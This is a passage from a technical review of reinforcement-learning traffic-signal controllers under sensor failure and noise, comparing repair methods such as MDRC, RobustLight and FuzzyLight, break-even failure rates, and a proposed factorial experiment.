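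Rewards go missing along with the readings, and DiffLight uses only the rewards that were recorded. With half the data missing at random, replacing the missing rewards with zero raised average travel time from 305 to 351 seconds in Hangzhou and from 290 to 374 seconds in Jinan.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Mei and colleagues' reward estimates on recorded data. In all 13 comparisons, it did worse than a controller that used the same learning algorithm without estimated rewards. However, that controller had trained on complete data, so the comparisons also measure the value of a complete training set.

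In the first Hangzhou dataset, travel time under DiffLight was 284 seconds with complete data, 305 with half missing, 326 with 70% missing and 878 with 90% missing. Chen and colleagues put its limit at around 70% missing data. When a quarter of the intersections had no data at all, travel time was 302 seconds if each of them had neighbours with data and 344 if one of them had no such neighbours.

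Simple averages sometimes worked better than generated values. With a quarter of the intersections in Jinan unobserved, Diffuser, an older diffusion-based controller that was given neighbour averages in place of missing inputs, beat DiffLight in two of three traffic datasets (295 seconds against 325, and 292 against 342).

DiffLight replaces the existing controller, whereas *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates repair from control so that the repair step can be added to an existing system. It uses one algorithm for noisy readings and another for missing ones, with reported improvements of up to 50.43% over leaving the readings unrepaired. But it needs a separate model for every city, and in the later MDRC tests it took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to fill in missing readings, which is too long for a controller that updates every second.

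### Learning to repair data in many cities

MDRC (September 2026) addresses both problems. Mingyuan Li is the first author of both papers, so the comparison between the two systems is between Li's new method and Li's earlier one.

MDRC skips many of the denoising stages, which cut the time to fill missing readings to between 73 and 86 milliseconds in the same tests. To make one model work in several cities, Li and colleagues used a method called *Reptile*. Training starts from a shared set of weights θ. For each of N source cities, the program trains a copy for a few steps, which gives city-specific weights φ(i). It then moves the shared weights part of the way towards their average:

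θ ← θ + μ × (1/N) × Σ ( φ(i) − θ )

Suppose a shared weight is 2.0, and training on one city would change it to 2.4 and training on another would change it to 3.0. The average is 2.7. With μ = 0.1, the shared weight moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.07. After many rounds, the shared weights should be a good starting point for any similar city. An operator can use them directly or first adapt them with a small local sample (50 or 100 records in these experiments).

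Adaptation helped much more with noise than with missing data. In transfers between Jinan and Hangzhou, it shortened travel times in 36 of 40 settings with noisy or deliberately distorted readings. When a quarter of the readings were missing, it shortened travel times in five of ten settings and lengthened them in the other five. A small local sample may contain too few of the combinations the model needs to fill large gaps.

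### MDRC's gains and failures

In the main tests of sensor loss, each intersection lost the sensor covering its western approach, or the sensors covering both its western and eastern approaches. Li and colleagues report that with max-pressure control and MPLight, the learned controller that uses differences between queues, MDRC's travel times were on average 12.75% lower than RobustLight's. With CoLight, they were about 3% lower.

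The table breaks down the result. Each value is the average travel time in seconds over five traffic datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou.

| Controller | One approach lost: RobustLight | One approach lost: MDRC | Two approaches lost: RobustLight | Two approaches lost: MDRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-pressure | 314 | 307 | 589 | 501 |
| MPLight | 332 | 348 | 739 | 566 |
| CoLight | 305 | 313 | 439 | 409 |

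MDRC's gain comes entirely from the cases where readings from two approaches were lost. There it was better with all three controllers, and in one Hangzhou dataset it cut MPLight's travel time by 52%. With one approach lost, it was slightly worse overall. MDRC did worse in nine of the 30 individual comparisons, seven of them with one approach missing. A city whose cameras fail one at a time would therefore gain speed and easier transfer from MDRC, but probably not shorter trips than with RobustLight.

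MDRC also did worse than RobustLight on a New York network of nearly 200 intersections when a quarter of the readings were missing and the model had no local data. After adaptation, it took 1,091 seconds, compared with 1,099 for RobustLight and 1,119 without repair, so neither method helped much. Li and colleagues suggest that the controller spread the errors, because it uses a graph to combine data from several intersections.

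For noisy readings, MDRC's travel times were 6.77% lower than RobustLight's on average. With max-pressure control, MDRC shortened travel times relative to no repair in all ten settings with Gaussian noise, usually by 1% to 3%, but lengthened them in five of ten settings with uniform noise. The largest increase was about 4%, and four of the five increases occurred at the higher noise level. One possible reason is that a diffusion model trains on Gaussian noise, so uniform noise differs from what it learned to remove. Max-pressure control also performs fairly well under noise without repair, which leaves less room for improvement.

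### The monitor that flags bad readings

MDRC needs a separate monitor to flag bad readings, and the main experiments don't account for the monitor's mistakes. Li and colleagues tested how much the monitor matters in an additional simulation, in which half the readings were missing and the monitor found only 60% or 80% of them. The controller received zeros for the missing readings that the monitor didn't find. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

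| Network and repair model | No repair | 60% of failures found | 80% of failures found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jinan, local model | 704 | 485 | 386 |
| Hangzhou, model from Jinan | 667 | 602 | 547 |
| Hangzhou, model adapted locally | 667 | 585 | 536 |

Repair helped in every case, but improving the monitor helped more than improving the repair model. In Hangzhou, a better monitor cut the time by about 50 seconds, while local adaptation cut it by 11 to 17. Fixed-time control, which follows a preset schedule, took 496 seconds in the main simulations of the same Hangzhou traffic, so a controller with repaired data could still do worse. In Jinan, where fixed-time control took 428 seconds, the controller with repaired data did better only when the monitor detected 80% of the failures.

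A missed failure does extra harm because of the masking equation. If the monitor misses a false zero, the mask marks it as known, and the procedure holds it fixed at every stage. The procedure then generates the missing readings as if the lane were empty, when it may be full.

Li and colleagues assumed that the monitor never raises a false alarm. A real monitor would sometimes flag a correct but unusual reading, such as a sudden queue after a concert. MDRC would then replace that reading with a more typical value, and the controller would lose accurate information when it matters most.

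### Nine hours at a real intersection

Li and colleagues also connected their system to equipment at an operating intersection in an unnamed city. Four roadside radars detected vehicles, and a small computer at the intersection turned the detections into lane data. A server received these data by optical fibre, ran the control program and returned a recommended phase. A commercial signal controller enforced the permitted phases and timings.

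The run lasted 9.16 hours and covered 32,389 one-second cycles. A decision was available in all but 69 of them (99.79%), and no recommendation fell outside the signal plan. Li and colleagues estimate that total processing takes about 38 milliseconds per cycle, well within the one-second interval, and that MDRC accounts for about 28 of those milliseconds.

However, they timed MDRC separately on the same type of server and added the result to the time for the rest of the system. They also tested its accuracy separately, on an hour of data recorded from 12 detector channels during a morning peak. They hid half of the channels, and MDRC estimated them from the others, the four previous states and the last signal phase. Its estimates were much closer to the real measurements than the incomplete data was, and local adaptation reduced the error further.

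The hardware run therefore shows that the equipment can deliver decisions reliably, and the recorded data show that MDRC can estimate real traffic. Nobody has yet shown MDRC controlling traffic during a real sensor failure. The hardware run didn't measure whether drivers waited less.

### FuzzyLight and errors in transmission

The controller in that hardware test was FuzzyLight, which has its own protection against a different fault. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed it to handle data that become noisy between the sensor and the controller. It uses *compressed sensing*, which recovers a signal from a few combined measurements if most of the signal's values are zero.

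FuzzyLight divides each lane into slices about as long as a vehicle and its safety gap. A table X contains a 1 for each slice with a waiting vehicle and a 0 for each empty one. The sensor multiplies this table by a random matrix A, which the controller also has, and sends the result. The controller receives y = AX + η, where η is the transmission noise. It then looks for the table with the smallest sum of absolute values that still matches the message to within an error δ:

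minimize ‖X‖₁ subject to ‖y − AX‖₂ ≤ δ

Finally, it replaces negative values with zero and rounds the rest to whole numbers.

For example, suppose a sensor covers three lanes at the same distance from the stop line and sends two sums, one for lanes 1 and 3 and one for lanes 2 and 3. If both sums are 1, there could be a single vehicle in lane 3 or one each in lanes 1 and 2. The method chooses the single vehicle because it gives the smaller total. This works well when the road is mostly empty, but in congestion the solution with more vehicles may be correct. Dividing the lanes into short slices helps because more of the slices are empty, though a long queue still fills many of them.

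Compressed sensing protects readings on their way to the controller, but it can't repair a dead detector. If the detector reports an empty lane even when vehicles are present, the table contains only zeros for that lane, and the controller recovers those zeros accurately.

Once the readings are recovered, a simple rule gives green to the phase with the most waiting vehicles. Reinforcement learning sets only how long the green lasts, within fixed limits. In one simulated Jinan dataset, average travel time rose from 254 seconds without noise to 264 at the standard noise level and 329 at five times that level. Noise affected the learned controllers without this protection much more.

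FuzzyLight is also one of the few partly learned signal controllers with results from real streets. Li and colleagues ran it for three months at 22 intersections in two cities and compared it with timings set by experts. During peak hours, vehicle throughput rose by 36% in one city and 24% in the other, while stops fell by 46% and 38%. At off-peak times, throughput rose by only 3% and 5%, as expected when roads have spare capacity, but stops fell by about half.

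The deployment measured throughput and stops, but not how well the system recovered from noise or sensor failure. The traffic authorities allowed a comparison only with the existing expert timings, so the gains could come simply from responding to traffic, and an ordinary actuated signal might have achieved some of them.

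## How the designs compare on the same tests

No study has yet tested state aggregation, dropout, graph networks and ensembles on the same sensor failures. The closest comparison comes from the experiments on MDRC, the diffusion-based repair system. Li and colleagues ran each controller with and without repair to measure its effect, so several unprotected controllers faced the same faults. These included CoLight, which learns with graph attention; MPLight, which learns without a graph; and max-pressure control, which follows a hand-written rule. Fixed-time control, which ignores the sensors, is the baseline.

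### Four controllers with the same faulty readings

The table gives average travel times in seconds over five traffic datasets, three from Jinan and two from Hangzhou. The averages are calculated here from the results Li and colleagues published for each dataset, with all five weighted equally. Uniform noise at scale 4.0 adds a random amount between −4 and 4 to each reading.

| Sensor condition | CoLight | MPLight | Max-pressure | Fixed-time |
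| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of four approaches lost | 342 | 460 | 391 | 416 |
| Two of four approaches lost | 627 | 938 | 1,070 | 416 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 3.5 | 397 | 419 | 301 | 416 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 4.0 | 414 | 438 | 305 | 416 |
| Uniform noise, scale 3.5 | 650 | 451 | 325 | 416 |
| Uniform noise, scale 4.0 | 664 | 469 | 331 | 416 |

With two approaches lost, CoLight did best of the three controllers that use sensors and max-pressure did worst in all five datasets, and all three were slower than fixed-time control. Under uniform noise, the order of their averages reversed. Max-pressure beat fixed-time control in all five datasets, while CoLight never did. The full reversal also appeared in three of the individual datasets. In one of the other two, from Jinan, CoLight slightly beat MPLight, and in the other, from Hangzhou, MPLight and max-pressure tied.

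The Gaussian results are harder to interpret. MPLight's average depends heavily on the second Jinan dataset, where it took 690 seconds at scale 4.0, with a standard deviation of 202 seconds between runs. Without that dataset, MPLight would average 375 seconds and CoLight 428, making MPLight the faster of the two instead of the slower. CoLight's overall average of 414 seconds is about the same as fixed-time control's, but CoLight was faster on all three Jinan datasets and slower on both Hangzhou datasets.

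CoLight handled dead sensors best of the three controllers but inaccurate counts worst. A controller's tolerance of missing readings therefore doesn't predict its tolerance of noise, so the best choice for a city depends on which problem its sensors have.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Li and colleagues don't discuss this contrast between the unprotected controllers, so these explanations are hypotheses. For missing readings, the most likely explanation is the hidden-queue loop. When the western and eastern sensors both read zero, max-pressure control detects no waiting traffic on the east–west road and keeps giving green to the north–south road as long as vehicles wait there. Losing only the western sensor does much less harm if opposing movements share a phase, as they usually do, because the eastern queue still triggers a green light that serves both. That would account for the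 jump from 391 to 1,070 seconds.

A learned controller may still give the neglected road an occasional green, because its network can assign a fairly high Q-value to a phase even when the readings for that phase are zero. CoLight could in principle also use its neighbours' readings, but in this test every intersection lost the same approaches, so the neighbours had no direct readings of east–west queues either. At most, their readings of turning traffic could provide hints. CoLight's advantage over MPLight may therefore have little to do with sharing data. The two controllers also compare phases differently, so the 311-second gap doesn't measure the benefit of the graph alone.

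Max-pressure control plausibly handles noise better than a neural network because its rule only adds and subtracts counts, whereas a network can turn an error of a few vehicles into a large change in Q-values. CoLight also takes in noisy readings from neighbouring intersections. Averaging independent errors should make them smaller, so these extra readings hurt performance only if the network amplifies their errors. Adding noise to the neighbours' readings alone, then to the intersection's own readings alone, would show which reduces performance more.

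Some results fit none of these accounts. Uniform noise slowed CoLight far more than Gaussian noise of the same nominal scale, but the definition of the Gaussian errors doesn't give their standard deviation, so the two scales may not be comparable. Li and colleagues also tested distortions chosen to change the controller's action as much as possible, within the same range of ±4. CoLight averaged 578 seconds under these (again calculated here), better than its 664 seconds under random uniform errors. The worst case must be at least as harmful as random errors, so such tests shouldn't be treated as an upper limit on harm. Presumably, how much a distortion changes the immediate action is a poor guide to how much delay it causes.

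The ranking may not hold in other cities. In a separate test on eight intersections in Cologne, max-pressure control was more sensitive to uniform noise than MPLight. The noise raised the average travel time of ordinary vehicles from 56 to 73 seconds under max-pressure and from 54 to 67 seconds under MPLight.

### Break-even failure rates

Unlike the Cologne test, the Jinan and Hangzhou tables don't include a result without noise, so we can't tell how much of each travel time comes from the fault. Comparing with fixed-time control avoids part of this problem, because travel time under a fixed schedule is the same at any missing rate. The table lists the break-even rate, at which a controller only matches fixed-time control, for every study that allows an estimate. Where that rate fell between two tested rates, it was estimated by assuming a straight line between them.

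| Study and test | Controller | Break-even missing rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rodrigues and Azevedo, lane readings fail in bursts | With or without dropout | Above 17% |
| Rodrigues and Azevedo, phase inputs fail in bursts | Without dropout | Below 17% |
| Rodrigues and Azevedo, phase inputs fail in bursts | With dropout | Above 17% |
| Shi and colleagues, Luxembourg | Lane-level graph model | 40% |
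| Shi and colleagues, Luxembourg | Vehicle-level graph model | 49% |
| Shi and colleagues, Luxembourg | Ensemble | Above 60% |
| Shi and colleagues, Manhattan | All three | Above 60% |
| Li and colleagues, whole approaches lost | MPLight | Below 25% |
| Li and colleagues, whole approaches lost | CoLight | Between 25% and 50% |
| Hu and colleagues, Hangzhou, heavy traffic | Graph attention | 6% |
| Hu and colleagues, Hangzhou, heavy traffic | No graph | 14% |
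| Hu and colleagues, Hangzhou, heavy traffic | HALight | Above 40% |
| *Sim2Signal*, Tempe | PressLight | 33% |
| *Sim2Signal*, Bullhead | PressLight | Below 5% |

At 60% missing data in Luxembourg, both graph models did worse than fixed-time control, while the ensemble did better. This is the clearest case of a defence improving a controller from worse than fixed-time control to better than it. But only speeds and positions were missing, which is much milder than losing 60% of lane detectors.

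The result also depends on the measure. The lane-level model in Luxembourg breaks even at 40% missing data when measured by delay, but at 35% when measured by average travel time. The simulator records travel time only when a vehicle reaches its destination, so the average leaves out any driver still held up by a false zero reading when the simulation ends. Queue length and delay include that driver, which makes them safer measures for this kind of failure.

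The schedule matters as much as the controller. If travel time rises steadily with the missing rate, then

break-even rate = (T_fixed − T_0) / k

where T_fixed is the travel time under the fixed schedule, T_0 is the controller's travel time with working sensors, and k is the number of seconds that each percentage point of missing data adds. Take a controller with a T_0 of 300 seconds and a k of 4. Against a schedule that takes 416 seconds, it breaks even at 29%. If engineers retimed the signals and cut the schedule's travel time to 360 seconds, the rate would fall to 15%, although the controller itself hadn't changed.

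Sometimes there is no break-even rate, because fixed-time control beats the learned controllers even when the sensors work. In the incident study by Nguyen and colleagues, fixed-time control took 76 seconds on a corridor of three intersections in Cologne, with working sensors and no incidents, and the best learned controller took 88. They report their test results as improvements over max-pressure control, which took 129 seconds on that corridor, so the 88 seconds would count as a 31% improvement. But max-pressure can be a very weak baseline. In their largest network, 21 intersections in Ingolstadt, it took 551 seconds, while choosing phases at random took 327.

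### Actuated control and the margin for error

Fixed-time control is also a weak baseline. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* criticizes studies that compare learned controllers only with preset schedules, since actuated signals are the prevailing practice. Its own tests, in which all detectors worked, used actuated signals with timings optimized separately for each traffic pattern by standard engineering software. In traffic similar to its training traffic, the learned controller still reduced delay by 11% to 32% compared with these signals, depending on the movement.

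Only Rodrigues and Azevedo compare actuated control with learned controllers when sensors fail. The learned controller beat actuated control in all six failure tests when trained with dropout, and in three when trained without it.

However, they ran those tests only in ordinary morning traffic, where the learned controller had the largest margin in travel time. Its margin was much smaller in their other scenarios, all of which used working sensors. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

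| Traffic | Learned | Actuated | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary morning | 202.0 | 300.4 | 98 |
| 30% less traffic | 168.0 | 170.8 | 3 |
| Surge before an event | 237.7 | 304.2 | 67 |
| Surge after an event | 306.0 | 319.4 | 13 |
| One approach closed | 196.8 | 227.3 | 31 |
| Lanes blocked by an incident | 257.7 | 324.0 | 66 |

With dropout, the sensor failures added between 13 and 84 seconds in ordinary traffic. If they added as much after a stadium event, the learned controller would do worse than actuated control in five of the six tests. The real effect could be smaller, or it could be larger because a queue the sensors miss grows faster in heavy traffic and a busy junction has less spare green time to clear it.

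### Which conventional controllers had perfect sensors

The comparison also favours actuated control because Rodrigues and Azevedo gave it correct readings throughout, while the learned controllers had failing sensors. Outperforming actuated control under these conditions is therefore strong evidence for dropout, but doing worse is only weak evidence against it, because a real detector fault would affect both controllers.

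By a rough calculation, actuated control would go from 300 to about 417 seconds if a dead detector raised delay by 50%, the low end of the Federal Highway Administration's estimate. That is much worse than the fixed schedule's 341 seconds. Only one of the learned controller's twelve failure results is worse than 417 seconds, at 436.8 seconds for long outages of phase inputs without dropout.

The hand-written rule in the Manhattan and Luxembourg tests had a similar advantage. It moves to the next phase when stopped vehicles outnumber moving ones on the incoming lanes. Shi and colleagues treat it as unaffected by missing data because they argue that conventional methods don't use speed or position. But a controller can hardly tell stopped vehicles from moving ones without some measure of movement, and in these tests a failed reading set a vehicle's speed to zero. Their single score for each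 city (1,144 in Manhattan and 754 in Luxembourg) therefore describes the rule with working sensors. The rule would have counted moving vehicles as stopped and changed phase too often if it had received the same false zeros as the learned controllers.

Li et al. and *Sim2Signal* tested max-pressure control under the same faults as the learned controllers, which makes their comparisons fairer. In both, max-pressure deteriorated badly as sensors failed.

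### Why the studies cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the percentages from different studies and declare a winner. The main traffic studies differ too much for that:

| Study | What fails | Result with complete data | Simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rodrigues and Azevedo | Lane or phase queues read zero, in bursts or one two-hour outage | Yes | AIMSUN |
| Shi and colleagues | Vehicles' speeds and positions read zero | Not for the two cities | SUMO |
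| Li and colleagues | Whole approaches disappear, or all readings are noisy | Not for Jinan and Hangzhou | CityFlow |
| *Sim2Signal* | Lanes fail for a whole episode, counts are noisy, or detectors cover too little road | Yes | CityFlow and SUMO |

The faults also occur at different points, so the same 20% missing rate can produce a slightly low queue estimate, an approach where no vehicles are detected, or a street full of vehicles that appear stationary.

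Training differs as well, so the ensemble's deterioration in Luxembourg and the dropout controller's resilience at a single junction come from different situations. The ensemble was tested in an unfamiliar city and had never trained with failures, whereas the dropout controller was tested in the setting where it had trained, and its training included failures.

Studies that simulate the same city do not necessarily run the same test. Three research groups simulated networks of 16 intersections in Hangzhou and ran fixed-time control on them. Average travel time was 609 seconds for Mei and colleagues, between 407 and 496 for Li and colleagues, and between 308 and 333 for Hu and colleagues. Fixed-time control uses no sensors, so the differences come entirely from the traffic, the schedules and the simulations. These differences are larger than most of the benefits the defences produced.

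Shi and colleagues wanted to compare their ensemble with CoLight, but CoLight runs on the CityFlow simulator and they used SUMO. They instead tested a lane-level version of their own graph model, which they describe as similar to CoLight. The substitute's results in Luxembourg aren't results for CoLight and can't be combined with CoLight's results in Jinan.

### What the newer benchmarks cover

*Sim2Signal* solves several of these problems. It covers ten networks of 1 to 16 signals at five locations. Before adding any fault, it checks that a controller performs about the same in the training and test environments. Lane detectors fail with a probability between 5% and 70% and stay broken for the whole episode. In other tests, detectors cover only the last 10 to 100 metres of each lane, or counts contain random errors. Every defence starts from the same trained controller and gets at most 300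 further training episodes.

It compares three types of defence: training on randomly varied faults, four kinds of encoder that try to produce a description unaffected by the fault, and a network that reconstructs the correct readings. Reconstruction had the lowest median loss across all the sensing tests. But when detectors failed outright, even the best defence tended to leave the controller worse off than no defence. This happened despite a selection method that favoured the defences, since the best one was picked separately for each network and setting after the results were in. The finding rests on one run per setting. There was also little to recover, because sensor failure did the least damage of the three kinds of fault, while limited detector range did the most.

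This seems to contradict the large benefit that Rodrigues and Azevedo found from training with failures. One possible reason is that the random training in *Sim2Signal* left out the two highest failure rates, 50% and 70%, whereas their 2019 controllers were trained and tested on the same failures. The random training also mixed noise, failures and short detection ranges, so the controllers may have learned a compromise that suited none of these conditions. The benchmark doesn't test the maximum rule, unit dropout, graph networks or ensembles.

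T-REX, the incident framework of Nguyen and colleagues, doesn't yet cover sensor failures, but its measures could be reused with some care. The *performance degradation index* divides the increase in travel time between training and testing by the travel time in training:

PDI = (I_test − I_train) / I_train

Incidents added only about 1% to MPLight's travel time in the Ingolstadt network of 21 intersections. The index was 0.65 when the test contained incidents and 0.63 when it contained none, and 1.65 divided by 1.63 is about 1.01. The rest of the 65% increase came from the policy doing much worse in testing than in its best training episodes. For sensor failures, the denominator should be the same trained controller's result on the same traffic with working sensors.

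Other traffic benchmarks, such as RESCO and LibSignal, make it easier to run many controllers under common conditions, but none compares defences against separate kinds of fault, according to the review in *Sim2Signal*. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tested its eight-phase controller only under changes in demand. When the traffic pattern changed greatly, a controller trained on a single pattern performed worse than actuated control on some movements, while one trained on three patterns outperformed actuated control on most. Training on varied sensor faults might help in the same way, though the mixed results with incidents and in *Sim2Signal* are reasons for doubt.

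### An experiment that would separate the defences

A *factorial experiment* could answer most of the open questions. It tests every combination of the features under study, so researchers can measure the effect of each feature and also how the features affect one another. Four choices have to be made before training:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queue inputs | One per lane | Longest queue per phase |
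| Unit dropout | None | 25% |
| Links between intersections | None | Graph network |
| Sensors in training | All working | Failing in bursts |

These give 2⁴ = 16 designs. Training each one ten times from different random starting weights would take 160 runs. All 16 should use the same learning algorithm, the same time-since-green inputs and similar network sizes. They should also all share weights across intersections, or the graph versions would differ from the others in weight sharing as well as in their use of a graph. During training, the simulator should calculate rewards from the true queues so that false rewards don't affect the comparison.

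The ensemble needs little extra work because researchers can combine controllers after training. Pairing the ten versions of each design gives five ensembles of ordinary models per design. A second set of 160 runs with distributional learning would allow mixed pairs like RGLight's and would show whether RGLight's robustness comes from averaging, the distributional model or the mixture. Researchers can also add reconstruction and a fixed-cycle fallback without retraining.

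The combinations matter because the benefit of one defence may depend on whether another is present. Suppose a failure adds 150 seconds to the average trip under an unprotected controller, 140 with dropout alone, 110 with failure training alone and 20 with both. Dropout then saves 10 seconds without failure training and 90 with it, and the 80-second difference is called the interaction. The 2019 experiment tested dropout only in controllers trained with failures, so it could not have detected an interaction between the two.

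Testing every combination is also efficient. Each main effect compares 80 training runs with 80 others, instead of 10 with 10. If separately trained controllers have a standard deviation of 18 seconds, as in one of the 2019 tests without dropout, the standard error of a main effect is

18 × √(1/80 + 1/80) ≈ 2.8 seconds

compared with 8 seconds for a single comparison of ten runs with ten. For an interaction between two features, it is 5.7 seconds. An effect of 15 or 20 seconds would be hard to miss in either case.

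Every controller should face the same recorded sequence of faults, introduced at the raw detectors before any merging or averaging. Testing missing rates of 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% would locate the break-even point, and the 0% test would supply the complete-data baseline that several studies lack. At each rate above zero, outages could last 20 steps, 200 steps or the whole test, and affect either scattered lanes or whole approaches, which makes 7 × 3 × 2 + 1 = 43 conditions including the baseline. A smaller set of tests could cover detectors stuck at a high value, random noise and steady undercounting. Controllers that train with failures should see only some of these patterns in training, so that the rest can be used to test whether they handle unfamiliar ones.

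Traffic should range from light to nearly saturated. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* limited demand to between 50% and 105% of the intersection's capacity, because minimum green times determine most decisions below that range and adaptive signals behave much like fixed ones above it. The networks in *Sim2Signal* would be a good starting point because they are calibrated and two of the locations use real American signal plans.

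The same tests should also include fixed-time, actuated and max-pressure control. The fixed-time schedule should be optimized for the traffic, and the other two should run once with perfect sensors and once with the same faults as the learned controllers. Researchers should report the longest time any vehicle waits on red as well as the average delay, because an average can look acceptable while one lane never gets a green light.

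A smaller version at a single intersection would still be useful. The graph network would not apply there, which leaves eight designs and 80 training runs. Rodrigues and Azevedo published their code and scenarios, so another group with the AIMSUN simulator could compare sixteen lane inputs with four merged ones under the original failures and finally measure how much the maximum rule contributes.
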